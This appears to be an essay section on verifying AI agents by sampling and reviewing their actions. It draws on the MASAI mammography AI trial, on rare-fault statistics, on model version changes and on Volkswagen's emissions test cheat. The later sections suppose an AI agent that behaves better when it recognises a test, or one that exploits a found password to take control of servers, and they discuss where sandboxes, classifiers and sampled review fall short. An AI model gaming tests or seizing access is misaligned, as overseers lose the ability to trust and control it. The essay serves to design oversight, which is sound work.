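The researchers checked for harm before the study ended. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found no sign that radiologists were detecting fewer cancers with AI support. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported that the AI group needed 44 per cent fewer readings. Radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers per 1,000 women in that group, with almost the same rate of false alarms.

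The interval cancers took longer to count because the researchers had to follow every woman for two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard double reading group, a ratio of 0.88 with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI support as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and the result just met that standard. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower in the AI group, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

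Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI support, but the number of interval cancers fell by only 11. If most of the 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the fall should have been much larger. Many would probably have appeared later, and those women may have gained from early treatment. Some might never have caused harm. The trial gives good evidence that hospitals can drop many second readings without missing more cancers, but weaker evidence that women's health improves as a result.

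A software company could run a similar trial by randomly assigning low-risk code changes to one reviewer or two, then counting the faults that users report over the next six months. The trial's precision would depend mainly on how many faults appear. If 2 per cent of changes are faulty, the company would need about 4,500 changes in each group to get roughly as many faults as MASAI had interval cancers. It could then rule out a large increase in faults, but not a small one.

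### Failures too rare to sample

None of these methods can measure a failure that happens once in a million actions. The US Department of Defense warned that its sampling plans were unsuitable for fault rates measured in parts per million, and few companies could make the three million careful checks needed to do so. People are also worst at finding faults this rare. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, a study of millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security, describes detection rates for the rarest items as "catastrophically low".

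If a company can identify the most dangerous actions, it can still have a reviewer read all of them and a sample of the rest.

The company can also test the agent and its safeguards separately. Suppose 3,000 checks that find no dangerous actions show that fewer than one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the sandbox then blocks all 3,000 dangerous commands that testers try. The sandbox probably misses fewer than one in 1,000 such commands. If the two kinds of failure are independent, fewer than one action in a million is dangerous and gets through, and the company has shown this with 6,000 tests instead of three million.

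The assumption of independence is the weak point. The commands that testers think of may be easier to block than those the agent would produce. Auto mode's classifier, for example, missed real actions that had gone too far at about three times the rate it missed generated attacks. If the company can't justify the assumption, it can reduce the damage by keeping backups the agent can't reach or by removing the agent's permission to delete records.

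### When the model changes

A good inspection record applies only to the system that was inspected. ISO intends its rules for one producer using one production process, and wants inspectors to treat each process separately. A new version of a model is in effect a new process, so the count of clean checks should go back to zero. For the company that checks 300 actions at two minutes each, this takes ten hours per update, which many companies could manage.

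Outcome studies have a harder time keeping up with new software versions. MASAI tested version 1.7 of the program Transpara, and the researchers completed their follow-up in December 2025, a year after version 2.1 had become available to hospitals. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, ran both versions on 117,709 old Norwegian examinations with known outcomes. The old version gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of the 737 cancers that radiologists had originally found, and the new version gave its top score to 93.5 per cent.

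The new version was better on average but not in every case. Under MASAI's rule, the update would have added a second reader for 58 of the cancers and removed one for 11. Among 200 interval cancers, 23 moved up to the top score and 24 moved down from it. A hospital that relied on MASAI's results would not have known about these changes.

Other organisations can copy the method by keeping an archive of old cases with known outcomes and running each new version on it before they switch. A company that uses a coding agent would store whole tasks, because a different model will issue different commands. The archive can't contain kinds of error that only the new version makes, so the company should also try the new version on a small part of its current work.

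All this requires knowing that something has changed. Customers can ask the developer to notify them of changes or let them stay on a fixed version. They can also run the same set of tasks every night and investigate if the results shift. The company's own changes matter too, because an agent that gets a new tool or a harder kind of job is working under conditions its record doesn't cover.

### Faults that no reviewer can recognise

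If reviewers can't recognise a certain kind of fault, their catch rate for it is zero, and 3/(n × d) sets no limit on how common it is, however many actions they check. Suppose they catch half of ordinary coding errors but never notice a subtle weakness in encryption. After 300 clean checks, the company can say that ordinary errors affect fewer than 2 per cent of actions, but it has learned nothing about the encryption. Planted faults won't reveal the gap either, since people can only plant faults they know about.

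Outcomes can reveal faults that reviewers would not recognise, because those faults can still cause damage. Companies that find such faults can then plant copies to teach reviewers what to look for. But some damage takes years to appear, and a wrong answer to a research question may never have an observable effect.

Other checks don't require a reviewer to recognise the fault. A company can give the same task to two systems built by different developers and investigate when their answers differ, though both may make the same mistake. It can run the finished software under realistic conditions. For some mathematical and software problems, it can demand a proof that a computer can check, such as one written in Lean. Where none of these checks is possible, the company should say that its error rate covers only faults its reviewers can recognise, and be slower to let an agent make decisions that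 other faults could affect.

### Systems that behave differently under test

People who check a sample of actions assume that the unchecked ones are similar. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution while the test lasted. Regulators could have repeated the laboratory test many times without discovering this. The investigation that exposed the company grew out of researchers' measurements on the road.

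An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test, so the company can check actions from the log of real work, choosing them at random after the agent has taken them. The agent then can't know which actions will be checked, provided it can't alter the log or see how the company chooses. Checking afterwards is too late for actions that someone must stop in advance. The company can hold every action of that kind for approval, so that the agent can't infer from the pause whether anyone will look closely.

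A company can also test whether its agent behaves differently when it is being tested. It might inspect 300 actions from an announced test and 300 similar ones from ordinary work, and find three faults in the first set and 12 in the second. If the true fault rates were equal, a gap at least that large in that direction would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. The company should then stop relying on test results and use the fault rate from ordinary work.

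The hardest case is an agent that behaves well in ordinary work and fails only in a rare situation, such as finding a password that would give it control of the company's servers. A random sample of last month's log will almost certainly contain no such situation. Testers can stage one, but the agent may recognise that it is staged. The company can still keep such passwords where the agent can't reach them, and require a person to approve any request for more access.
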